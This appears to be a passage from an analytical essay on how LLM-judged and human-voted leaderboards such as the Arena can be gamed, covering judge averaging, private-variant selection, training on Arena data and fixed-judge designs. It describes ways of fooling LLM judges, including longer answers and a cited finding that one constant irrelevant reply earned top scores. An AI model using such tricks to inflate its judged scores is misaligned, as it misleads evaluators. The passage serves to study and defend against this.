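Averaging reduces noise that differs between judges and prompts, which a developer can exploit by choosing among them. It does not reduce an error that all the judges share. If all three judges overrate long answers by 30 Elo points, a developer can still gain the full 30 points by making a model's answers longer.

The "right value" in the simulation of confidence intervals does not address this error, because Messing defined it as the average of the three judges and five prompts. Messing states that the method measures reliability and that checking whether judges are correct requires outside evidence. On the study's matches, the gain was 32 points for the full average and 45 for human votes. This smaller gain therefore doesn't mean that the judges are better than people, since an average of 15 verdicts is steadier than a single vote.

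Messing compared the judges with the original human votes. When the judges rated answers from 1 to 5, averaging raised their agreement with the voter from 67.0% to 72.5% of matches. When they chose directly between the two answers, agreement rose only from 68.3% to 69.6%. Averaging therefore improved accuracy as well as stability, if the voters' preferences are the standard. Even after averaging, the judges disagreed with the voter on more than a quarter of the matches, and some of that disagreement must be due to differences in taste between voters.

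### Disclosure, entry limits and fixed judges

Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every private variant's rating, with no option to withdraw it. A reader who could see all 27 of Meta's ratings would know whether the chosen one was well above the rest or only slightly ahead. Readers would still have to correct the published rating themselves, but they would have the number of attempts and the spread of ratings that a correction requires. The drawback for developers is having to reveal results for products they may never release. Some would probably move their testing to private panels or in-house LLM judges, where outsiders couldn't count the attempts.

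"The Leaderboard Illusion" also recommends a limit on private variants, for example three at a time per developer. If the ratings of identical entries have a standard deviation of 5 points, luck adds an average of about 10 points to the best of 27 variants, but only about 4 to the best of three. However, a developer could get around a limit on simultaneous entries by testing nine batches of three. A limit on the total number of variants per release would be stricter, provided the operators could recognise entries submitted under other names.

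Unlike disclosure, a limit on private variants also reduces how much data a developer can collect. Each variant receives questions from real users, which the developer can use for training. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70% raised its win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions with an LLM judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain with human voters. The objection is fair, but the result still suggests that training on Arena data can raise a judged score much more than general ability.

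Designers of benchmarks with LLM judges can also use the same judge, version and prompt for every entry, so that developers cannot choose a combination that favours them. Messing assumes, for the 56-point gain, that the judge and prompt can vary between entries, so keeping them the same would remove part of that gain even without averaging.

A fixed judge still has preferences, and developers can select or train variants to suit them, as in Zhou's experiments with small models. In an extreme case, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) found in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that giving the same irrelevant reply to every question could reach top scores on three LLM-judged chat benchmarks.

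Using a fixed panel of several judges and prompts makes the ranking depend less on one model's preferences, but it costs more. On a separate safety benchmark, Messing estimates that three judges with three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design costing 120 times as much would cut it by only another 5%. Beyond the first few judges, the money is probably better spent on human checks or reference answers.
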